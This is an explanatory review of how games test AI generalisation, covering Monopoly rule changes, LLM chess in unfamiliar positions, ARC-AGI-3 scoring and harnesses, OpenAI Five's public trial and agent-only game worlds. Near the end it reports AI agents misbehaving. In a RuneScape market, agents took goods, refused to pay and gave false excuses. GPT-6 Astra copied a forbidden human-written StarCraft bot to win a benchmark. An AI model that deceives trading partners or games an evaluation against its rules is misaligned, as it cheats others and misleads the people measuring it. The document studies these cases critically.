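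The evaluators tested this program on more than 60 hidden changes in at least 600 tournaments of 100 games. It raised no false alarms. It detected every change in eight of the nine categories and 80% in the ninth. It missed some changes because it never did anything that would reveal them. For example, a rule about building on the green properties has no visible effect until someone owns the whole group.

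After the changes, the program won between 74% and 99% of its games, depending on the category. Thai and colleagues also ran it with the parts that detect and respond to changes switched off, which helps show how much of this success came from adaptation.

| Type of change | Games won with adaptation | Games won without it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, such as choosing to stay in jail | 83% | 76% |
| Relations, such as having to build evenly on a colour group | 82% | 68% |
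| Interactions, such as loans between players | 90% | 73% |

The program could already win most games without detecting that the rules had changed. Adaptation added between 7 and 17 percentage points to its win rate. A high win rate after a rule change is therefore poor evidence of adaptation unless researchers also test the same program without its ability to adapt.

These programs have a large advantage over the Atari players, because their developers knew that the rules would change and built them to adapt. The developers also supplied much of the programs' knowledge of Monopoly. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (Peng, Balloch and Riedl, 2021) proposes a program that learns more for itself. It builds a graph of the rules from experience, revises it when a prediction fails, and then practises in imaginary games that follow the new rules. This could save it from learning the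 altered game entirely through real play.

### Language models in unfamiliar chess positions

Without access to a language model's training data, researchers have to estimate what is familiar to it. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used the popularity of chess positions as a guide. They left the rules unchanged and created three sets of 500 positions:

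- *Familiar positions* come from well-known openings. Each appears at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
- *Near-familiar positions* are the result of ten random legal moves by each side from the normal starting position. None is in the database, but most still look like the early part of a game.
- *Random positions* have the two kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares. Many could never arise in a real game.

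The researchers gave each model a position as a line of text and asked for the best move. They used the chess engine Stockfish to measure each move's *centipawn loss*, which is how much the move worsens the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. A perfect move has a loss of zero. They capped the loss at 1,000 and gave illegal moves that maximum.

The table shows how often each model suggested an illegal move.

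| Model | Familiar | Near-familiar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 82% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 28% | 68% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3% | 21% | 65% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2% | 17% | 72% |

The models had to write each move in two notations. The GPT figures are based on the notation that gives the starting and finishing squares, and the Gemini and Claude figures are based on standard chess notation. GPT-5's overall rate with minimal reasoning was about four percentage points higher in standard notation, so small differences between the companies' models don't mean much.

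Claude's figure for random positions is also too high. The researchers limited its answers to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), and it ran out of space in 200 of the 500 positions because it began reasoning before giving a move. Its illegal-move rate in the other 300 was 54%. Those positions may have been easier for it, so its rate across all 500 could have been higher than 54% without the limit.

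### Why illegal moves are the cleaner measure

The models' centipawn losses rose along with their illegal moves. Gemini's average loss was 14 in familiar positions, 207 in near-familiar ones and 729 in random ones, while Claude's was 35, 434 and 830. But much of the increase comes from the penalty for illegal moves, which accounts for 516 of Gemini's 729 points in random positions.

Even among legal moves, a larger loss could reflect a harder position. Random positions often contain immediate threats and unbalanced forces, so an ordinary mistake can lead to a much larger loss. Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that the researchers ran for two seconds per position, had average losses ranging from 4 to 54 across the three sets. The researchers therefore also compared each model with a player that chose legal moves at random. In random positions, none of the GPT models with little or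 no reasoning did better than this player, even when the researchers ignored the models' illegal moves.

Testing for illegal moves avoids most of this problem because the rules never change. A bishop moves the same way on a strange board as on a familiar one. Anyone who knows the rules can check a move step by step without knowing whether it is good. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment by Reingold and Sheridan in which people had to detect checks on a board that used unfamiliar letters instead of the usual chess symbols. They took longer, but both novices and experts still made errors less than 1% of the time.

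However, obeying the rules is harder in some positions than in others. The player to move is in check in 54% of the random positions, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones and 3.4% of the near-familiar ones. A player in check must deal with it immediately, so many normal moves become illegal. Checks account for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves in random positions, depending on the model.

Checks don't fully explain why GPT-4o made more illegal moves in less familiar positions. With positions involving a check excluded, its rate of illegal moves still rose from 33% in near-familiar positions to 52% in random ones. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning had trouble almost only with checks, making illegal moves in 22% of the random positions where it was in check and in about 1% of the others.

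Some errors may also come from misreading the position. A model has to reconstruct the board from a line of letters and numbers, and it may misread an unusual line even if it knows how the pieces move. The researchers tried two ways of writing the move but only one way of describing the board.

By contrast, the small chess model of Mészáros and colleagues mostly followed the rules in unusual positions, even when it played badly. The comparison is rough because this model was trained only on chess and tested on different positions. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn to follow the rules more reliably than Gemini and Claude did when they answered with little reasoning.

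### Does reasoning only help with familiar positions?

Pleiss and colleagues ran Gemini and Claude at their lowest reasoning settings to make the companies' models roughly comparable. This limits what the results show about those models at their best, because reasoning helped GPT-5 a great deal. With moderate reasoning, its average loss fell from 51 to 12 in familiar positions, from 493 to 72 in near-familiar ones and from 846 to 299 in random ones.

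The researchers suggest that reasoning mainly helps models use what they have memorised, because GPT-5's loss in random positions was 16 times its loss in familiar ones with minimal reasoning and 25 times with moderate reasoning. But this ratio rose because the loss in familiar positions was already close to zero and fell further. The difference between the two losses shrank from about 795 points to 287.

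Their other evidence is that each 1,000 tokens of reasoning cut the loss by 23% in familiar positions and only 4% in random ones. GPT-5 used about 17,000 tokens on a random position and 3,400 on a familiar one. Even a person who wasn't relying on memory would think longer about a strange position and gain less per minute. The results show that reasoning is less efficient in unfamiliar positions but still prevents most of the illegal moves.

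The study also found that average loss fell by 71% in familiar positions and 9% in random ones from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, it fell by 70% in familiar positions and 6% in random ones. With little reasoning, then, the newer models improved mainly in familiar positions. All of these models are older than the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models in the ranking by Plomecka and colleagues, so the error rates may not hold for the newest systems.

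### What each design controls

The three experiments deal with difficulty in different ways and leave different questions open.

| | HackAtari | Monopoly | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Appearance or the way the game works | Rules, objects or layout | Only the position |
| Check on difficulty | People play the easier version | The same program plays with adaptation switched off | The rules for legal moves stay the same |
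| Chance to learn from the change | None for the programs | The rest of the tournament | None |
| Main weakness | People had extra practice and could keep learning | Opponents never adapt, and no people took part | Random positions contain far more checks, and no people took part |

A program could do well in one of these experiments and badly in another. A fixed Atari program might survive a change of colour because it never relied on colour, but be unable to learn a new rule. A Monopoly program might do badly for ten games after a change and then recover, which would count as failure in HackAtari. In the chess study, the rules stay the same, and a model only has to apply them in a strange position.

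The experiments also differ in how easily developers can train for them. SAIL-ON kept the changes secret from the developers to prevent this. HackAtari is public, and Blüml and colleagues warn that future programs may become good at its particular variations. Secrecy matters less in the chess study, because anyone can generate another 500 random positions.

Evaluators could combine these methods by hiding a new set of simplified Atari games from developers, as SAIL-ON did with its rule changes, and letting programs and people practise each one for the same number of games. A comparison group could keep playing the original, to separate adaptation from ordinary practice. For chess, Pleiss and colleagues suggest using rare positions that can arise in real games, matched with familiar ones for material and number of legal moves, and giving the same positions to people. They also suggest showing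 the model a list of legal moves. If it still chose poorly, the problem would be in judging moves, not just in knowing which ones are legal.

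## Experiments with games the system has never seen

A chess program that starts from a random position can still apply the usual rules for moving pieces, and a Monopoly program can still apply most of its rules after one of them changes. Evaluators can remove that help by using a game that is entirely new to the player. They then have to decide whether to explain the rules.

### Programs that receive the rules

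In 2005, researchers at Stanford University launched an annual competition in General Game Playing, in which developers entered programs without knowing which games the organisers would pick. Before each match, the organisers sent every program the complete rules in a logical language that defined the starting position, legal moves, the effect of each move and the conditions for winning. The programs had a short time to prepare and then played without human help.

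Developers couldn't supply opening moves or a formula for judging positions, so they needed methods that work in any game. One was Monte Carlo tree search, which the program CadiaPlayer used to win the competition in 2007 and 2008.

A program that has a game's complete rules can simulate any move before making it. Most modern video games can't provide the fast, accurate simulations that planning programs depend on, according to NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, a summary of a 2026 paper by the games researcher Julian Togelius and colleagues. A person who starts an unfamiliar video game has to find out what the buttons do by pressing them.

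### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can learn games it has never seen. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 as the third in a series of tests of how efficiently AI learns new skills. It uses small video games, whereas the first two tests used static puzzles.

The player sees a grid of 64×64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn, it can press a key, undo its last action or select a cell, though most games offer only some of these options. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the full prompt for the official tests. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and how to format its replies. The model has to work out everything else, including what counts as winning.

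The foundation set up its own studio to make the games. Its designers avoid letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They rely on ideas that people grasp without special training, such as objects bouncing off each other or some objects chasing a goal. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

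The studio checks that two games are different enough by comparing the programs that solve them. If one program can solve both games and is no more than half the combined length of two separate solutions, the games are probably too similar. The studio also runs a random player for up to a million steps to make sure that luck alone doesn't complete any level after the tutorial.

The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It keeps another 55 "semi-private" and uses them to test commercial models. Because these models run on their developers' servers, there is a small risk that the games will leak. The foundation keeps the last 55 fully private and uses them in its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them, which limits how much a developer can gain by practising on the public set.

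### What "humans score 100%" means

The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a test centre in San Francisco. Each participant had a 90-minute session, no instructions and one attempt at each game. The foundation paid them $5 for every game they finished. Half of all attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them had finished.

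ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sums up the results as "Humans score 100%." This means people have solved every game, not that a typical person solves all of them. A game could qualify even if eight out of ten people failed it. OpenAI later estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games under the scoring system used for AI.

### The action-efficiency score

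That scoring system measures how many actions a player needs, because a player who understands a game should need fewer than one who tries everything. Only actions in the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the AI took to complete it, the score for the level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. An uncompleted level scores zero. The table shows the scores for a level with a baseline of 20 actions.

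| AI's actions | h/a | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 4% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 25 | 0.8 | 64% |
| 20 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 2, reduced to 1.15 | 132% |

The last row follows the foundation's equation, although the accompanying text gives the maximum as 115%. The official tests stop a model once it has used five times the baseline, so a completed level scores at least 4%.

The score for a whole game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so later levels count more. The game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a game with five levels, a model that completes only the first four scores at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 67%, however efficiently it plays. The final result is the average over all the games.

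A model could therefore score 64% by finishing every level with 25% more actions than the baseline, or by playing efficiently but failing the last level of most games. The score isn't the percentage of games solved, and only the results for each level can distinguish these two weaknesses. The score also can't rise above 100%, so it stops distinguishing between players once they are all somewhat faster than the median person.

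### From under 1% to 81%

ARC Prize gave the score of frontier AI at launch as 0.26%. That was GPT-5.4's result, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By April, the foundation's table had Claude Opus 4.6 in first place with 0.5%. Progress was slow at first. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Scores then rose quickly, as these results with the foundation's standard harness show.

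| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.26% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a report on the results that the foundation released on 4 December.

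The foundation relaxed its scoring after the launch, which accounts for a little of the rise. According to The Decoder, the original baseline was the second-best of ten players, with no extra credit for beating it. If the median finisher, the new baseline, needs 1.5 times as many actions as the second-best player, the same play would score up to 2.25 times as much as before. GPT-6 Astra's score is about 240 times GPT-5.4's, so nearly all of the improvement comes from better play.

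### What the model is allowed to remember

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses, which differ in what they carry forward from one action to the next. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with one of them.

With the *standard harness*, the model keeps only its visible replies and a record of the game, and loses the private reasoning behind each action. In the version that OpenAI examined in July, the harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One frame of the game has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold at most 42 frames.

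The *Provider Adapter* uses features that the model's developer offers to all its customers. It preserves the model's private reasoning between actions, in a form outsiders can't read. When a conversation becomes too long, it replaces the older parts with a summary (compaction) instead of deleting them.

ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six settings of *reasoning effort*, which controls how much the model thinks before it replies. The costs cover all 55 semi-private games and are rounded to the nearest $100.

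| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Replacing the standard harness with the adapter raised Astra's score by more than 35 points at every reasoning effort setting. With the adapter, changing the effort changed the score by only about three points. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

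Effort did matter with the standard harness, where the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. A model that loses its reasoning after each action has to work out the situation again, and more effort presumably helps. But low effort led to a worse score than none, possibly because a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. In cases Astra solved with both harnesses, which included public games, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

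### Missing memory or a different test?

OpenAI had already argued that the standard harness withholds memory that its models normally have. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI's Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders describe GPT-5.6 Sol spending a long time on each action and making little progress. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning during a task, and its products keep it too. When Bigio and Sanders preserved the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens.

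The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and traced their low scores to recurring mistakes in reasoning. But OpenAI's experiment suggests that some apparent reasoning errors, at least by its own models, came from a lack of memory.

Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games, which are easier than the games the foundation uses for official scores such as Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. With the standard harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Sol was better than Opus 5, although a headline in The Decoder said OpenAI had claimed it was.

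Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that different settings make companies harder to compare, but considers this acceptable if the settings and costs are reported clearly.

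The opposing view is that the adapter changes the test. ARC Prize says that the standard harness provides all the information a player needs, and that a future AI with human-level generality should be able to win with it. On this view, deciding what to write down is part of the skill being tested. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. With the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

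The adapter contains no information about the games, so the 99.9% is good evidence that Astra can learn unfamiliar games of this kind. The 62.7% is evidence only of how well Astra plays when its reasoning is discarded after every move. The lower score is useful in a stress test because it shows that Astra depends on its earlier reasoning, which the higher score doesn't reveal. This dependence matters to anyone who plans to use the model in software that discards its reasoning.

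The choice of harness can also reverse a ranking. With the standard harness, Gemini 4 Argon scored 31 points below Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2%, but it scored 97.5% with an adapter.

A harness built for particular games can carry over to some new games but not to others. Researchers at Duke University developed one using three public games, and ARC Prize then tested it on games outside that set. With the harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of a game called TR87 but zero on another called BP35. Without it, the model scored zero on both.

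Other harnesses let a model write its own tools. In one called PRO-LONG, Astra played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then others to handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers could not run code.

### Fewer actions than people

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and about half as many on average. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes this as effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark, although Astra did better than parity on the measure that ARC Prize chose.

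ARC Prize was surprised to find that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people, even when it solved a game. In its notes, Astra kept track of each game in a compact notation it invented, recording for example its position, what it was carrying, which way it was facing and the exact order in which to extend or shorten parts of a mechanism.

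The baseline is the median result among people who completed a level, so it leaves out those who gave up. This makes the comparison harder for the AI on difficult levels, where only the better players finish. But half of the finishers did at least as well as the baseline, so an AI can beat it without beating the best people.

Counting actions also leaves out the time and money spent on thinking. Astra's highest-scoring run cost about $342 a game, compared with about $13, before bonuses, for each game a person attempted. People also had only 30 minutes per game and no scratch pad. A comparison based on time or money could give a different answer, but it would not measure how much experience a player needs to learn a game.

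### Does AI still fail at unseen video games?

Togelius of NYU and colleagues argued in 2026 that AI still can't play a video game it has never seen. They gave three reasons. Programs that learn by trial and error become experts at the exact game they practised and fail when that game changes slightly. Planning programs need a simulation of the game. Language models do surprisingly badly at unfamiliar games, and their successes at familiar ones often depend on software that people have built for those games.

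Later results have made the claim about language models outdated, at least for small turn-based games. Astra learned games it had never seen, with supporting software that wasn't specific to any of them. The paper was right that performance can drop sharply without such software, but the important support here was ordinary memory, not advice about the game.

The claim about trial-and-error learning still holds. The Atari programs that stopped crossing the road when the cars stood still are a good example. The ARC-AGI-3 results don't affect the claim because they come from a different kind of model.

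Togelius and colleagues also say that language models can't build up and refine knowledge over long periods of play. Astra did this during an ARC-AGI-3 game, but most people finish or abandon those games in a few minutes. The researchers think a truly general player would learn a new game in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours, without earlier exposure or massive simulation. They propose a test on 100 popular games.

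ARC-AGI-3 does not test that proposal. Its games have no real-time action, no randomness and a small set of controls, and ARC Prize says that their fixed rules and goals don't represent the complexity of the real world. Popular games often require fast reactions, a sense of three-dimensional space and plans that last for hours. A system could do very well on ARC-AGI-3 and still be unable to see or react quickly enough to play popular games.

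One difficulty with the proposal is that popular games also have the most walkthroughs online, which a language model may have read. Evaluators could use games released after the model's training cutoff, but even these may closely resemble older ones. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after its training cutoff. The game is a sequel, so much of what people have written about the original may still apply.

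### Generating new games

Another way to test systems on games that aren't in their training data is to generate new games automatically. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025), Verma, Huang and colleagues had a language model invent two-player games, describe their rules in words and write the code to run them. They trained an opponent for each game by letting it play against itself. The models they tested received the rules, the current position and a list of legal moves, and their score was the share of games they won against these opponents.

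Models that answered without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, won 7–9% of their games. Reasoning models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, won 31–36%. These models are much older than those in the December ARC-AGI-3 results, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current systems would do.

The test is closer to General Game Playing than to ARC-AGI-3, because the players don't have to discover the rules. Its main advantage is that researchers can generate new games whenever the old ones become familiar. But the games can only be as original as the model that invents them, which may recombine ideas from well-known games. The opponents are trained through self-play, so they may also have weaknesses like KataGo's, and a model could win by exploiting one instead of playing well.

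### Keeping the game's identity secret

*Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, consists of 100 positions from an undisclosed, puzzle-like variant of a well-known game. To create them, Epoch AI generated random games, stopped each one partway through and kept the positions with a single best move. A model receives each position as text and has to submit the best move. An illegal move counts as wrong.

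Epoch AI doesn't publish the prompt, any example positions or the models' answers, so that developers can't prepare models specifically for the game. A model may still know the original game very well, which makes the test unusual.

It also has drawbacks. Outside researchers can't check whether the puzzles are sound or why a model fails at them. The companies that run the models still receive the positions during testing, much as they do with ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games. And with only 100 puzzles, a model that solves half of them has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a small difference in scores is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

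### How long does a hidden game stay unfamiliar?

Developers can prepare a system for a hidden game's format without seeing the game. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with its earlier puzzles, intentionally or not. Those puzzles represent colours as numbers. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the prompt didn't mention the test or explain which number stood for which colour, but the model used the right colours in its reasoning.

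The foundation also describes how a company could deliberately prepare a model. The model invents puzzles in the same format and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the company trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, a hidden one will probably resemble at least one of them. A company could do the same with games, and outsiders can't tell whether one has.

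The system that took second place in the foundation's competition in June had rules telling it to prefer clicking on small, button-like shapes in rare colours (ARC Prize, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1*). This kind of preparation for the format could help in many hidden games without knowledge of any particular one. A language model could pick up similar habits by practising on games that resemble the hidden ones.

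Tufa Labs, which placed first, found that hand-made tools made its model worse, and that most of its gains came from better models and from letting the model see images of the board. The third-placed developer found that results on the public games poorly predicted results on the hidden ones.

By December, specially prepared systems were doing well even on the fully private games. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and the runner-up's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), reports a score 1.40 points lower, in a field of 4,923 teams. The best entry in a 2025 preview competition had scored 12.58%. Some of this progress must come from stronger underlying models, but the scores alone don't show how much.

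Each of the foundation's tests has stayed difficult for less time than the one before. The first, from 2019, remained difficult for about five years. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 90% on the second about 16 months after that test's release. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on the third after about six months, and TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported a perfect score in November. The cause could be faster AI progress, without any special preparation for the tests, or it could be developers' growing familiarity with the series.

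The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. If scores fall, it will be hard to tell whether the new format or the harder tasks caused the drop. Changing only the format would better measure how much familiarity with it helps. Designers could make one set of new games for the current grid and another with, say, hexagonal cells and different controls, and use human testers to match the two sets for difficulty. If a model did much worse on the hexagonal games, its earlier scores were probably due in part to practice with the old format.

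## Observations from public and persistent games

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose what to change or trained the opponent themselves. Developers can also let many people or AI agents play freely and watch what goes wrong. This can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, but it is usually hard to tell how common they are or what causes them.

### OpenAI's Dota 2 trial

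In *Dota 2*, two teams of five try to destroy a building called the Ancient in each other's base. Each player controls one hero, while computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards the enemy base along three lanes. Players can see only the areas near their own team's units and buildings.

OpenAI Five, a system that controls a whole team, learned to play Dota 2 over ten months. It played 80% of its practice games against its current version and the rest against older ones. On 13 April 2019, it beat the world champions, OG, 2–0. Berner, Brockman and colleagues point out in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that winning one match doesn't prove that a program can handle everything people might try. OpenAI already knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-on-one bot, and wanted to know whether they could beat Five too. From 18 to 21 April, it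 let anyone play against Five online in a trial called Arena.

OpenAI Five's win rate depends heavily on which games you count. It won 7,215 of its 7,257 competitive games, and only 29 of the 3,193 teams beat it. One team won ten games, and only three others won three in a row, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019).

| Games counted | Five's wins | Five's losses | Five's win rate |
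|---|---|---|---|
| All competitive games | 7,215 | 42 | 99.4% |
| All except abandoned games | 4,075 | 42 | 99.0% |
| Games against teams that won at least once | about 133 | 42 | 76% |
| The best team's ten-game winning streak | 0 | 10 | 0% |

People often quit when they were losing, or before play began, and OpenAI counted these games as wins for Five. The third row is an estimate based on GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, which reports that teams with at least one win won 24% of their games.

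The ten-game streak lowered Five's overall win rate by only 0.14 percentage points, but luck can't plausibly explain the streak. Even a team with a 24% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row less than once in a million attempts.

Joyletto's *OpenAI’s bots trounced humans 7,215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how one team beat OpenAI Five. The players attacked along separate lanes and avoided group fights. They kept Five's creeps away from their base, because buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby. They used invisibility to escape ambushes, and to attack buildings and get away. Five was slow to defend its Ancient, so players who had bought items for damaging buildings could destroy it quickly. ESTNN's *Open AI has a 99%+ Win-Rate Over Human Players* also reports that Five had trouble with invisible heroes.

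Five relied heavily on large group fights and had practised only against versions of itself, so it probably had little experience of a team that refused to fight. OpenAI had also switched off its learning during the trial, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* explains, so a strategy that worked once could work again.

Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against human-programmed bots. The winners' ratings give this some support. The 115 players who beat Five had an average rating of 6,500, and 63% held the game's top rank. Irpan (2019) had joked before the trial that a million teams rated around 3,000 would have to win eventually, but most of the winners were rated far higher. Still, their ratings don't show how much skill the ten-win strategy requires. Arena closed after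 four days, which left little time to see whether weaker players could copy the strategy, as amateurs later copied the ring attack in Go.

The trial also covered only a small part of *Dota 2*. Five could play with 17 of the game's 117 heroes, which allowed 6,188 different teams of five instead of about 168 million. OpenAI later trained a new version from scratch that won more than 98% of its games against Five, which shows that Five wasn't close to perfect despite its record against the public.

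In a Reddit thread during Arena, a player asked OpenAI's developers why Five sometimes placed four wards, which reveal part of the map, in the same spot. The developers suspected that Five was making room for more valuable items, but said they could only theorise.

### RuneBench and the shared RuneScape server

Max Bittker, a game designer, has built a toolkit that lets AI agents play a recreation of the 2004 version of *RuneScape*, an online role-playing game. Players gather materials, make goods, fight and trade. The agents play by writing short programs, so the game tests their programming as well as their decisions. Bittker uses the toolkit for a timed benchmark called RuneBench and for a public server that many agents share.

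RuneBench gives an agent a single skill to improve, such as mining or cooking. Bittker's *runebench* lists 15-minute and 30-minute versions of the tasks. The agent can search guides taken from the game's wiki, so it doesn't have to discover the rules for itself.

Bittker's *RuneBench* scores an agent by its highest rate of gaining experience points in any 15-second window. Bittker explains that an earlier version counted total points, which favoured agents that repeated a simple task and never explored. But the new score can hide long periods of failure. Suppose one agent earns 10 points a second for 30 minutes, while another earns 40 points a second for 15 seconds and nothing for the rest of the 30 minutes. The second agent gets four times the score, although the first earns 30 times as many points. A stress test would also need to report the bad periods.

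Bittker warns that the small number of runs and the complexity of the game make comparisons between models noisy.

Bittker's *RS-SDK* describes the shared server as bots-only, with a leaderboard, faster levelling than the original game and unlimited running energy. Chat is off by default to protect agents from scams and *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. This precaution shows that Bittker takes the risk seriously, but it doesn't show how often such attacks happen.

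PlayGround.ru reports that the agents' cheap labour made wood and raw fish almost worthless, and that groups of agents fought over a scarce ore called runite. Enterprise DNA's *An agent-only RuneScape server is producing real emergent economics* describes inflation and a return to barter, but offers no data.

PlayGround.ru also describes a market in which 24 agents worked as miners, smiths and alchemists. They had to hand over goods or gold without knowing whether their partner would honour the deal. An agent running Grok 4.6 took armour from smiths, refused to pay and blamed a stuck script. It finished with the second-most gold. A Gemini 4 Argon agent delayed its payments and blamed a slow spell animation.

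Some Claude agents were too trusting. One decided not to report a cheater because their earlier deals had been honest. In another test, Claude agents playing smiths agreed to fix the price they would pay for ore, but one posted the plan in the public chat, where the miners could read it.

These stories suggest weaknesses that a test with honest partners would miss. However, PlayGround.ru doesn't report how many markets there were or how often each kind of agent cheated. Bittker's account of RuneBench covers agents working alone and mentions play between agents only as future work, so the stories are not benchmark results.

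Even if every detail is accurate, the behaviour may depend more on the role than on the model. An alchemist who received armour before paying for it had an opportunity that a miner might not have had. Researchers could separate the two effects by repeating the market many times and giving each model every role.

### Other worlds of agents

*Fortune* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company Emergence AI ran five simulated societies, each planned to last 15 days. The society run by Claude was largely stable and had no crime. The agents in Grok's society committed 183 crimes and died out within four days.

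Each society was run only once, which gives little evidence of how often either outcome would happen. If a society dies out in its only run, the true chance of extinction could still be as low as 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Counting each crime as a separate observation doesn't solve this problem, because one crime can provoke the next.

What agents don't do is also hard to interpret. In *SpaceMolt*, an online space game for AI agents, almost no agents traded directly with each other. Both had to be docked at the same station at the same time, which the game's developer says was hard to arrange. The developer then added an exchange where an offer could wait until another agent accepted it. PC Gamer's *This space MMO was coded by AI, is played by AI* (2026) reports that the agents spent most of their time mining and that its writer had seen no piracy, although the game allows it.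 The agents may be capable of piracy but have no reason to attempt it, so its absence is weak evidence about how they would behave elsewhere.

### A borrowed StarCraft bot

StarSkirmish asks language models to write bots that play *StarCraft: Brood War*, a strategy game from 1998. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are the strongest language models on it, but their bots are still worse than the best human-written ones, according to Infobae's *GPT-6 Astra no duda en hacer trampas* (2026).

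In October 2026, after losing to human-written bots, Astra replaced its own program with a copy of Stardust, one of the strongest of them. Bauer reports in *GPT-6 Astra schummelt bei StarCraft-Experiment und kopiert einfach einen bestehenden Bot* that models could practise against established bots but were not allowed to read their code. The organiser, Kai McPheeters, restored Astra's earlier program. Astra then continued with its own code and beat some of the top-tier bots.

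Clubic's *GPT-6 Astra a tenté de tricher à StarCraft* points out that credit for any wins with Stardust would have belonged to its author, Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen. StarSkirmish is supposed to measure how well a model can write a StarCraft bot. A win with a copied bot mainly shows that the model can find and run someone else's, but the league table would not have shown the difference.

The incident therefore exposed a weakness in the test as well as in Astra's behaviour, because the test let Astra download code from the internet and relied on Astra to follow the rules. People have exploited similar gaps. In 2018, they entered many barely changed copies of one of Nielsen's bots in tournaments. The licence for Nielsen's later bot, Stardust, therefore forbids anyone to enter a modified copy in a StarCraft AI competition without permission.

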